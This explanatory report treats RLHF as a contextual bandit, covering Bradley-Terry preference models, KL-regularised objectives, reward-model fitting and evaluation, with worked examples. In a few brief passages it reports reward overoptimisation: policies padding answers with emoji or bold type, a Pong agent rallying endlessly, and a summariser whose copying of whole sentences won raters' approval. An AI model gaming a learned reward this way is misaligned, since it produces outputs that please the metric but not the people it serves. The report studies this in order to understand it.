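# Contextual bandits and direct preference optimisation for aligning language models from human feedback

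## Alignment from human comparisons as a contextual bandit problem

Learning from human comparisons adjusts a language model after its initial training on text. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and training on many such picks teaches the model to give better answers. Most developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although some versions involve no reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 and named the resulting models InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

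Theorists study this process as a *contextual bandit*, a decision problem in which a learner sees a context, takes one action and gets a reward for that action only, with no later consequences. The context is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. Here, though, nobody observes the reward, so the learner has to infer it from people's choices, which always leaves some uncertainty.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

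The most direct way to teach a model good answers is to have people write them. Ouyang and colleagues began by training a model on about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers. But writing answers is slow, and a model trained to imitate them is unlikely to become better than the people who wrote them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that relative judgments of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

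*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. The researchers used it to teach a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips. No person can show Hopper how to move its joints, and it is unclear how to write a formula that rewards a backflip. But people can easily choose the better of two short video clips, and 900 such choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to teach Hopper the backflip.

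People could also give each answer a score. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) mentions NVIDIA's HelpSteer, whose annotators rate five attributes of an answer, and mathematical problems, where a program can award 0 or 1 by checking against a known solution. For anything less clear-cut, people do not use a scale consistently. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

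Their experimental evidence on this point is more mixed than is usually reported. They trained some systems on comparisons and others on scores, taking both from the simulator's true reward. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games the two gave clearly different results, but neither was consistently better. No human gave any of these labels, so the experiment is evidence about which signal is easier for a network to fit. People also score inconsistently, which is a separate observation and matters more for language models.

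Comparisons are easy to collect, but each choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. To get more information from each prompt an annotator read, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine answers, which gives between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons.

### From slot machines to prompts

The name "bandit" comes from slot machines. *Model-Free Preference Optimization*, Truong's Stanford lecture slides, describes the *multi-armed bandit* as a player at a row of machines who, to maximise total winnings, must decide which to play, how often and in what order. Each pull reveals the payout of one machine, so the player has to split the pulls between machines that have paid well so far (exploitation) and machines that are largely untried (exploration).

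In a contextual bandit, the learner receives information before each pull. For example, an advertising system receives information about a visitor, shows one advertisement and records whether the visitor clicks. It gets no feedback on the advertisements it didn't show. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) distinguishes bandits from full reinforcement learning by their feedback, since a bandit learner relies on an immediate response, while in reinforcement learning an action can also change the situations that follow.

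In a *dueling bandit*, the learner pulls two arms and finds out only which did better. Truong's example is film recommendation, where nobody can directly measure how much a viewer would enjoy a film, but the viewer can say which of two is more appealing. In a *contextual dueling bandit*, the learner first sees a context, then proposes two actions and finds out only which one the judge preferred. Both settings were studied well before they were used to train chatbots. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, trace dueling bandits to work by Yue and colleagues in 2012 and the contextual version to Dudík and colleagues in 2015.

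Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, spell out the translation to language models, which is close to word for word:

| Bandit term | Language model |
|---|---|
| Context | The prompt, x |
| Action | A whole answer, y |
| Policy | The language model, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability for each prompt, π(y \| x) |
| Reward | How good the answer is in people's eyes, r(x, y), which nobody observes |
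| Feedback | Which of two answers an annotator preferred |

Practitioners have also described alignment as a bandit problem. Ouyang and colleagues call their training set-up a "bandit environment", which presents a customer's prompt, takes a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. Machine translation researchers had earlier taken a similar approach, treating a full translated sentence as a single action and learning from users' sparse and noisy reactions to it, according to *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025).

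The contextual bandit model fits a single question and its answer. It assumes that an action has no later consequences, but in a long conversation an early reply affects what the user asks next, so the problem becomes full reinforcement learning. One can also treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, which matters mainly for the training algorithm. Single exchanges are still the most common case in the theory, and this report covers only those.

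### What is unusual about this bandit

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) defines the set of actions as every string of tokens up to a maximum length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of exactly 100 tokens, compared with a few dozen machines in a casino. No physical process could try them all. Nearly all are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too many for anyone to judge each of them once.

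Learning is possible only because answers resemble one another, so a judgment on one carries over to others. Li and colleagues model this by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer. The features can come from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed, so the comparisons only have to determine the weights. Real reward models are more complicated, but they also rely on judgments carrying over to similar answers, and they make errors where this doesn't hold.

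In a standard bandit problem, the learner observes the reward for each action it takes, even if that reward is random. With human comparisons, it observes only which response a person chose, so it must assume a rule connecting choices to rewards before it can estimate the rewards. If that rule is wrong, more data will not correct the error.

Despite these two difficulties, alignment has one large advantage over the textbook bandit problem, where the player starts with no knowledge and pulls arms at random. The starting model, called the *reference policy*, has already learned from text and demonstrations, so it gives most of its probability to readable and relevant answers. Zhao and colleagues point to evidence that sampling several answers from the reference policy and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest gives results that rival those of carefully tuned reinforcement learning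 on open-ended conversation. Much of the work is therefore shifting probability among answers the model could already give.

### The rule that links choices to rewards

Almost all of this research uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a reward and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

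$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each is preferred half the time. As the gap between their rewards grows, the probability that the better answer is preferred rises but never reaches 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

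This report uses one invented example throughout. Someone asks a model why the sky is blue, and the model can give only three answers. Answer A is vague ("it has to do with sunlight"). Answer B is correct but brief (air scatters blue light more than red). Answer C gives the same fact and adds why sunsets look red. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C beats A with probability σ(2) = 0.881. B beats A, and C beats B, with probability σ(1) = 0.731, because the reward gap in each pair is 1.

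People's choices depend only on the differences between rewards. Rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would produce the same choices as rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so comparisons cannot show whether an answer is good in absolute terms.

The model also assumes that a single reward for each answer can explain people's preferences, which rules out cyclic preferences. If people tended to prefer C to B, B to A and A to C, no set of rewards would fit. Theorists who want to allow cycles drop the reward and look for a von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy.

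### What training tries to maximise

If the reward were known exactly, the obvious aim would be to give the best answer every time. It never is, and an estimate is reliable only near the answers that people compared. Zhao and colleagues give an example of what happens elsewhere: a policy that maximises a learned reward without restraint may fill its answers with bold type and emoji because the reward model happens to like them. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy:

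$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the expected reward, and the second is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the trained policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy gives more probability to answers that the reference policy would seldom give. The number β is the weight on this divergence, so a larger β keeps the trained policy closer to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues credit the penalty with keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate and with preserving variety, since without it the model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

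This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt and define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β), then dividing by the sum Z so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^{\star}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Now write the objective for that prompt as a single average and substitute this definition:

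$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})
&=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]\\
&=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\star}(y\mid x)}\right]+\beta\log Z(x)\\
&=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\star})
\end{aligned}$$

The term β log Z does not depend on the policy being trained. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two policies are identical. So the objective reaches its maximum only at the policy just defined, where its value is β log Z.

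In the example, suppose the reference policy assigns probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to A, B and C. With β = 1, the sum is Z = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2.718 + 0.2 × 7.389 = 2.793.

| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (vague) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.179 | 0.037 |
| B (correct, bare) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.292 | 0.163 |
| C (correct, explained) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.801 |

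Even with the true rewards known, the best policy at β = 1 gives the vague answer 18% of the time. Always answering C would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of log 5 = 1.609, for a net value of 0.391. That is less than the 0.7 from leaving the model unchanged, and much less than the optimum of 1.027. Halving β raises the net value of always answering C to 1.195, closer to the new optimum of 1.306.

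*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this form makes the optimal policy random. It gives some probability to every answer that the reference policy could give, whereas the optimal policy in an ordinary bandit always takes the best action. For rewards between 0 and 1, no answer's probability changes from its reference value by more than a factor of exp(1/β) in either direction. Penalised training reweights answers the model can already give, so an answer with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever its reward, and one with a tiny probability needs a very large reward to become common.

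Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, therefore presents the result as an idealised calculation for a finite set of actions that explains the form of the objective. Practical methods try to approach the optimum without enumerating the answers. The formula still describes the goal in recent work such as *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026), which uses the same penalised bandit with a reference policy that gives every answer some probability. Many theoretical papers write η for 1/β, so a small η in those papers means a strong penalty.

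### Where the comparisons come from

*Offline data* are comparisons that developers collect once, before training. *Online data* are comparisons that they collect during training, on the current policy's answers. In the offline setting of *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), both answers come from the reference policy. In its online setting, the latest policies generate new answers each round, and a new judgment is collected. Bandit theory developed around the online case, but Rafailov and colleagues observe that language model training typically uses a fixed batch of comparisons.

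Practice often lies in between. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models that had seen only demonstrations, and some from models they had already trained against a reward. Companies can also gather comparisons from users, as ChatGPT does when it occasionally shows two answers and asks which is better. Liu and colleagues point out that collecting comparisons from users changes what counts as a good query. Showing a bad answer to a paid annotator costs only the annotator's fee, but showing one to a user gives that user worse service.

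The distinction matters because it affects *coverage*, which is how well the compared answers include the kinds of answer that a policy would give. Suppose developers draw pairs at random from the reference policy in the example. About 30% of the pairs set A against B, 20% set A against C, and only 12% set B against C. (The remaining 38% contain the same answer twice, which happens only because the example has so few answers.) Yet B against C matters most for a model that has already learned to avoid A. With online data, developers draw pairs from the current policy instead. If that policy is the β = 1 optimum, 31% of the pairs set B against C.

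Zhao and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient, D², in the simpler case where people give scores. For two candidate reward functions and an answer, they divide the squared difference between the candidates' rewards for that answer by the average squared difference over the reference policy's own answers. D² is the largest such ratio over all answers and all pairs of candidates. When it is large, two candidates can look almost the same on the data and still differ sharply on another answer. For example, if two candidates agree on A and B but differ by 1 on C, which appears a fifth of the time, their average squared difference is 0.2 and the ratio for C is 5. If the reference policy gave C only twice in a thousand answers, the ratio would be 500, and telling the candidates apart would take correspondingly more data.

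Poor coverage can cause visible failures. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward predictor captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The same mechanism applies to language models, but the size of the effect may differ because the behaviour of these game-playing agents changes far more during training than that of a penalised language model.

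Preference data needs to cover prompts as well as answers. A reward model trained on many comparisons for science questions may be inaccurate on legal ones. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) distinguishes the prompts used to collect preference labels from those on which the finished policy will be judged.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about the reward, which more comparisons would reduce. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is variation in human choices that would remain even with unlimited comparisons.

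Suppose ten people compare C with A, and each chooses C with probability 0.881. The share who choose C will typically differ from 0.881 by about 10 percentage points. With a thousand people, this typical error, which reflects epistemic uncertainty, falls to 1 point. But even someone who knew the rewards perfectly could not be sure which the next person would choose, and would expect A to win about 12% of the time. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, and collecting more comparisons does not reduce it.

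Real annotators often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues report that theirs agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which they regard as quite high for such a complex task. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two people who independently compare C with A should agree in 79% of cases, and two who compare B with A should agree in only 61%. The reported figure is therefore about what one would expect if typical pairs of answers lay between one and two units of reward apart. We cannot tell from an agreement rate why people differ. Some of the disagreement may be carelessness, and some may come from stable differences in taste, which the Bradley-Terry model with a single reward treats as noise.

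The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse because both can produce a predicted preference near 50%. A reward model may predict an even split because people are divided, or because its training data included no similar answers. Another hundred comparisons would be nearly wasted in the first case but might be the most useful ones to collect in the second.

### Where uncertainty about the reward enters

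The first place is in fitting the reward, where many reward functions are compatible with a finite set of comparisons. Training usually returns one of them without indicating how different the others are. If the dataset never included C, rewards of 0 and 3 for C explain the choices equally well.

Uncertainty matters again when training optimises the policy against that fitted reward. In the closed-form optimum, an estimate for C that is too high by 1 multiplies the odds of C against every other answer by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5. Optimisation also favours the answers with the highest estimates, and among a vast number of possible answers, many of those estimates will be too high. *Overoptimisation* occurs when the learned reward rises while the quality it stands for stops rising or falls. The KL penalty limits this, but it penalises distance from the reference policy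 whether or not the reward there is well established. A more selective remedy is *pessimism*, which scores an answer below its estimated reward in proportion to the uncertainty of the estimate.

Uncertainty also matters when choosing which comparisons to ask people for next. Suppose C happens to do badly in early comparisons, so its fitted reward is 0 instead of 2. With β = 1, the policy then produces C only 13% of the time. If new pairs come from that policy, C appears in fewer of them than it did at the start, and the mistake takes longer to correct. A learner that tracked its uncertainty about C could request comparisons involving C directly.

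## Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Because nobody observes the reward, most systems train a second network to estimate it. This *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. It is trained so that differences in score predict which answer people choose. Researchers developed the modern version of the method in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and by 2022 OpenAI researchers had adapted it to language models. They kept the loss function but dropped most of the methods for tracking uncertainty.

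### Learning a reward from video clips

Christiano and colleagues trained agents that act step by step. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the game screen, and takes an action. Normally the simulator would also return a reward, but the researchers withheld it. Instead, a network called the reward predictor estimated a reward for every step. Three processes ran at the same time:

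1. The policy acted in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to increase the total predicted reward.
2. The system took pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, from the recorded behaviour and sent them to a person to compare.
3. Supervised learning updated the reward predictor to fit the choices collected so far.

None of these processes waited for the others, so the reward kept changing while the policy trained on it.

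For each pair, the person could choose a clip, declare a tie or click "can't tell". The average answer took 3 to 5 seconds. A choice became a label μ of (1, 0) or (0, 1), a tie became (½, ½), and the researchers discarded pairs that people could not compare. To predict a choice, they added up the predicted rewards r̂ over each clip and applied the Bradley-Terry model to the two totals:

$$\hat P(\text{clip 1}\succ\text{clip 2})=\sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)\Big)$$

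Here o and a are the observation and action at each step. The predictor then trained on the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal L(\hat r)=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\Big[\mu_1\log\hat P(\text{clip 1}\succ\text{clip 2})+\mu_2\log\hat P(\text{clip 2}\succ\text{clip 1})\Big]$$

When the person picks a clip, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to that clip. The loss is 0.105 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.303 if it was 0.1.

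After early experiments, the researchers changed this basic recipe in several ways. They trained an ensemble of three predictors, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, and averaged their normalised outputs. For each predictor they held out 1/e (37%) of the data for validation, which is also the share that drawing with replacement misses on average. They adjusted a penalty on large network weights to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss, which limited how far a predictor could memorise its comparisons.

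They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. If the difference between the two totals is d, the predicted probability becomes 0.9σ(d) + 0.05, which never exceeds 0.95. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, the loss from one misclick on an obvious pair grows without limit as the gap between the totals widens. With the 10% assumption, it cannot exceed 3.0.

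Finally, the system drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the three predictors disagreed most. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation to uncertainty, and later methods for choosing comparisons are more careful.

### How well it worked in 2017

To make sure the agents learned only from the comparisons, the researchers blanked out the score on the Atari screens and removed signals such as an episode ending when a robot falls over. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, generated from the true reward, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward directly. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it was higher for behaviour that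 usually comes before success.

Human choices were usually somewhat less useful than simulated ones, ranging from half as efficient to equally efficient. For a robot called Ant, human choices worked better than simulated ones because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which was better guidance than the simulator's own bonus for staying upright. The human results come from a single run per task, though, and one of the paper's authors gave the feedback for two of the tasks.

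The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. In Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 simulated comparisons were enough to match or come close to training on the true reward. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on simulated comparisons improved substantially but never did as well as those trained on the true reward. The agent trained on human choices failed to complete the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the true reward with the standard algorithm. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

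The researchers also used comparisons to train behaviours that had no reward function. Besides the 900 choices behind Hopper's backflip, they used 800 to teach a robot called Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars. They made these choices themselves. They estimated that 5,000 Atari comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing, so collecting fewer would not have saved much.

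The researchers then used simulated comparisons to test the method with parts removed one at a time. Collecting every comparison at the start produced the endless Pong rallies described earlier, so gathering them throughout training helped. Choosing queries by disagreement was less successful, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. Using a measure of uncertainty to choose queries therefore does not always improve data collection.

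Comparing single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons for the same result. A longer clip gave more information per comparison but less per frame, and people needed some time to understand even a very short one. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

### From clips to whole answers

This was sequential reinforcement learning, not a bandit problem, because the algorithm had to find behaviour that produced high reward over many steps. The predictor was hard to train for a similar reason. On the robotics tasks, each choice covered 15 to 60 steps, and the person choosing did not indicate which of them mattered.

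The problem became bandit-style when people began to judge complete outputs. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked with a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters. A person read a passage and four possible continuations and picked the best. The reward model gave each continuation a single score, and the loss generalised Bradley-Terry to four options:

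$$\mathcal L(r)=-\,\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

Here y_b is the continuation that the person picked. With two options, this loss is the same as the pairwise loss. Each training episode consisted of one prompt and one answer.

Five thousand judgments were enough to train a model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. The results for summarisation, which used 60,000 judgments, were less encouraging. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, yet raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. The researchers concluded that raters had not been judging the quality the researchers wanted,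 perhaps because looking for copied text is a quick way to check that a summary is accurate. A reward model that predicts such choices well will reproduce the raters' mistake.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept one score per summary but collected the data differently. They sent comparisons in large batches, retrained between batches and stayed in close contact with the raters. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the approach from a single task to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers submitted.

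In all three projects, the language model wrote one token at a time, and the training algorithm treated each token as a step. But the reward came only after the last token, and nothing outside the model changed in between, so the complete answer can be treated as a single action, as in the contextual bandit. The drawback is that a person's choice doesn't show which sentence made an answer better.

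### The procedure for a language model

Developers first collect comparisons by sampling two answers to each prompt and asking a person to choose one. Ziegler and colleagues initially asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted during training as raters got used to the changing quality of the answers.

The second step is to build the network, usually by copying a language model that has already had some training on demonstrations and adding a linear layer, with random initial weights, that turns the model's final internal representation into one number. The copied model can already process language, so it only has to learn from the comparisons which features people prefer. Its strengths also carry over to the reward model. When Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for *RewardBench 2*, those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is strong at mathematics,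 were better at judging mathematical answers than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried using one network as both the policy and the reward model, without success. They had at most 60,000 human judgments but 2 million training episodes for the policy, and found it hard to train the network well for both roles without overfitting the judgments.

The third step is to minimise the loss, which for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l is

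$$\mathcal L(r)=-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If d is the difference between the two scores, the slope of the loss is −(1 − σ(d)), so the size of each correction equals the probability that the model assigned to the wrong answer. Pairs that the model confidently gets wrong therefore change it much more than pairs it already predicts correctly with 95% confidence, which barely change it.

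Ziegler and colleagues made only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. This became standard practice, but Malik and colleagues found that a second pass sometimes helps. They had trained eight of their 18 best reward models for two passes.

The last step is to measure accuracy on comparisons that the model has not seen.

### How large is the gap between two answers?

Suppose ten people compare answers A and B from the example, and nine prefer B. Let d be the reward of B minus the reward of A. The total loss is

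$$\ell(d)=-9\log\sigma(d)-\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

Its slope is 10σ(d) − 9, so the minimum lies where σ(d) = 0.9. That gives d = ln 9, or about 2.2, which is more than twice the true difference of 1. When the true difference is 1, nine or more of ten raters choose B about one time in five, so an overestimate this large is not rare.

If all ten prefer B, the loss is −10 log σ(d), which keeps falling as d grows, so the best estimate is infinite. A regularisation penalty makes the estimate finite. Adding ½d² to the loss gives d = 1.63, while adding one tenth of that penalty gives d = 3.36. The raters agree on which answer is better, but the estimated size of the difference depends heavily on the penalty weight the developer chose.

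Assuming that 10% of answers are random does not solve this. When nine out of ten votes agree, the assumption raises the estimate from ln 9 to ln 17, or 2.8, because carelessness now accounts for part of the dissent. When all ten agree, the estimate is still infinite.

Such cases are common in real datasets. Ziegler and colleagues had only 5% of their queries answered more than once, and a pair with one rater is always unanimous. The scores stay finite mainly because the same network weights score every answer. If two pairs are similar but people chose differently, neither score gap can grow very large without increasing the loss on the other pair. Weight penalties and short training also help. For an unusual kind of answer, few other comparisons limit the score, so that score depends more on the network's starting point and training settings than on people's judgments.

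### A separate constant for every prompt

As noted earlier, adding the same amount to every reward does not change the predicted choices. The amount can even differ from prompt to prompt. Take any reward model r and add an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

The loss contains only these differences, so r and r′ fit every possible dataset equally well. A reward model might score the three answers about the sky at 0, 1 and 2 and three answers about tides at 7, 8 and 9. The worst answer about tides would then outscore the best answer about the sky, and no comparison between answers to the same question could reveal a problem. It is therefore risky to use raw scores to find prompts that a model handles badly, or to discard every answer below a fixed score.

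The constant c(x) does not change the optimal policy when training uses a KL penalty. In the closed-form optimum, adding c(x) to the reward multiplies both exp(r/β) and the sum Z by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels.

Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, used pairs of clips that generally started from different situations, so people's choices also linked situations to one another. Adding the same amount to the reward at every step still left the predictions unchanged, because both clips had the same length, but adding an amount that varied with the situation would have changed them.

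Developers usually pick a convenient zero point for the scores. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the original model's answers. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries scored 0 on average. Each group applied a single shift to all prompts, so the differences in scores between prompts remain arbitrary.

Unlike shifting the rewards, rescaling them changes how strong the KL penalty is relative to the rewards. In the example, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.78 under the reference policy, so dividing by it widens the gaps between answers from 1 to 1.28. Using β = 1 with the rescaled rewards is equivalent to using β = 0.78 with the original ones. Values of β from two projects are therefore comparable only if their rewards are on the same scale.

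### What held-out accuracy measures

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the rater's chosen answer higher. Guessing gets 50%. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size by about 1.8%. At that rate, a 5% improvement from data alone would take more than 20 times as many comparisons.

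Their reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with raters 66.5% of the time on news articles, which it had not seen in training, while raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. A perfect reward model could score higher than 66.9%, because it always sides with the majority, whereas either of two raters may make the minority choice. If raters choose independently and with the same probabilities, their agreement rate implies that a perfect model would score between 67% and 79%. The higher figure applies if all pairs are equally difficult, and the lower one if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

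An average can also hide specific weaknesses. The same model scored the original summary above a version with people's roles swapped 97.2% of the time. But when raters had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Training against this model would reward unnecessary length.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the differences between scores. *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, includes some questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if its scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right answers. In the other five categories, it has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing gets 25%.

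### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its usefulness depends on how developers use the model. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers (here, 16) and the reward model picks one. Scores on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. This close relationship makes sense, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

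When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, the relationship was much weaker. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring ones failed to improve the policy. These had started from a different model than the policy, even though both starting models came from the same base version of Llama. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a good policy, and advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

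Razin and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing the rewards of the answers it gives. If those rewards are nearly equal, the policy has little to learn from, even when the reward model ranks the answers perfectly. They measure the spread of rewards by the variance over the policy's answers, and prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as this variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold smaller variance therefore makes the lower bound on this time ten times larger.

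The same reward model can suit one policy and be of little use to another. Suppose a reward model scores A, B and C at 0, 0.1 and 2, which is the right order. Under the example's reference policy, the variance of its scores is 0.62, almost the same as for the true rewards (0.61). But under a policy that gives the three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, the variance is only 0.04, compared with 0.26 for the true rewards. This second policy almost never produces C, so most of what it could learn is to prefer B to A, and the reward model gives those two nearly the same score.

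Razin and colleagues tested the idea on a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model in place of human preferences. They trained five new reward models on different mixtures of pairs from the policy and pairs from a standard dataset. They also built a sixth that ranked every answer correctly but compressed the differences in reward. The table shows four of the six.

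| Reward model | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the standard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the standard dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the six reward models, the improvement in true reward after one pass of training correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the standard dataset. The average of variance and accuracy predicted it best, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation does not show that accuracy is harmful, because six models is a small sample and the result is partly due to the deliberately compressed model. In a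 second experiment, with publicly available reward models, the model with the highest variance was inaccurate. It produced the largest rise in the reward used for training, but not in the true reward.

The table also shows the effect of coverage. The reward model trained only on the standard dataset scores highest of the five on that dataset, at 76.2%, but is the worst at ranking the policy's own answers. Testing on a public benchmark has the same limitation, because the benchmark's answers come from other models.

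Newer evidence on benchmarks is limited. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models capture individual users' preferences, compared three benchmarks by how well their rankings of reward models matched the rankings of the policies trained with them. The best benchmark reached a rank correlation of 0.37 for reinforcement learning and 0.26 for best-of-N, and the other two were between 0.03 and 0.14. These values are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the paper ranked only six reward models, too few to distinguish correlations of this size from chance. The policies in the 2025 experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown how closely the results apply to the largest current models.

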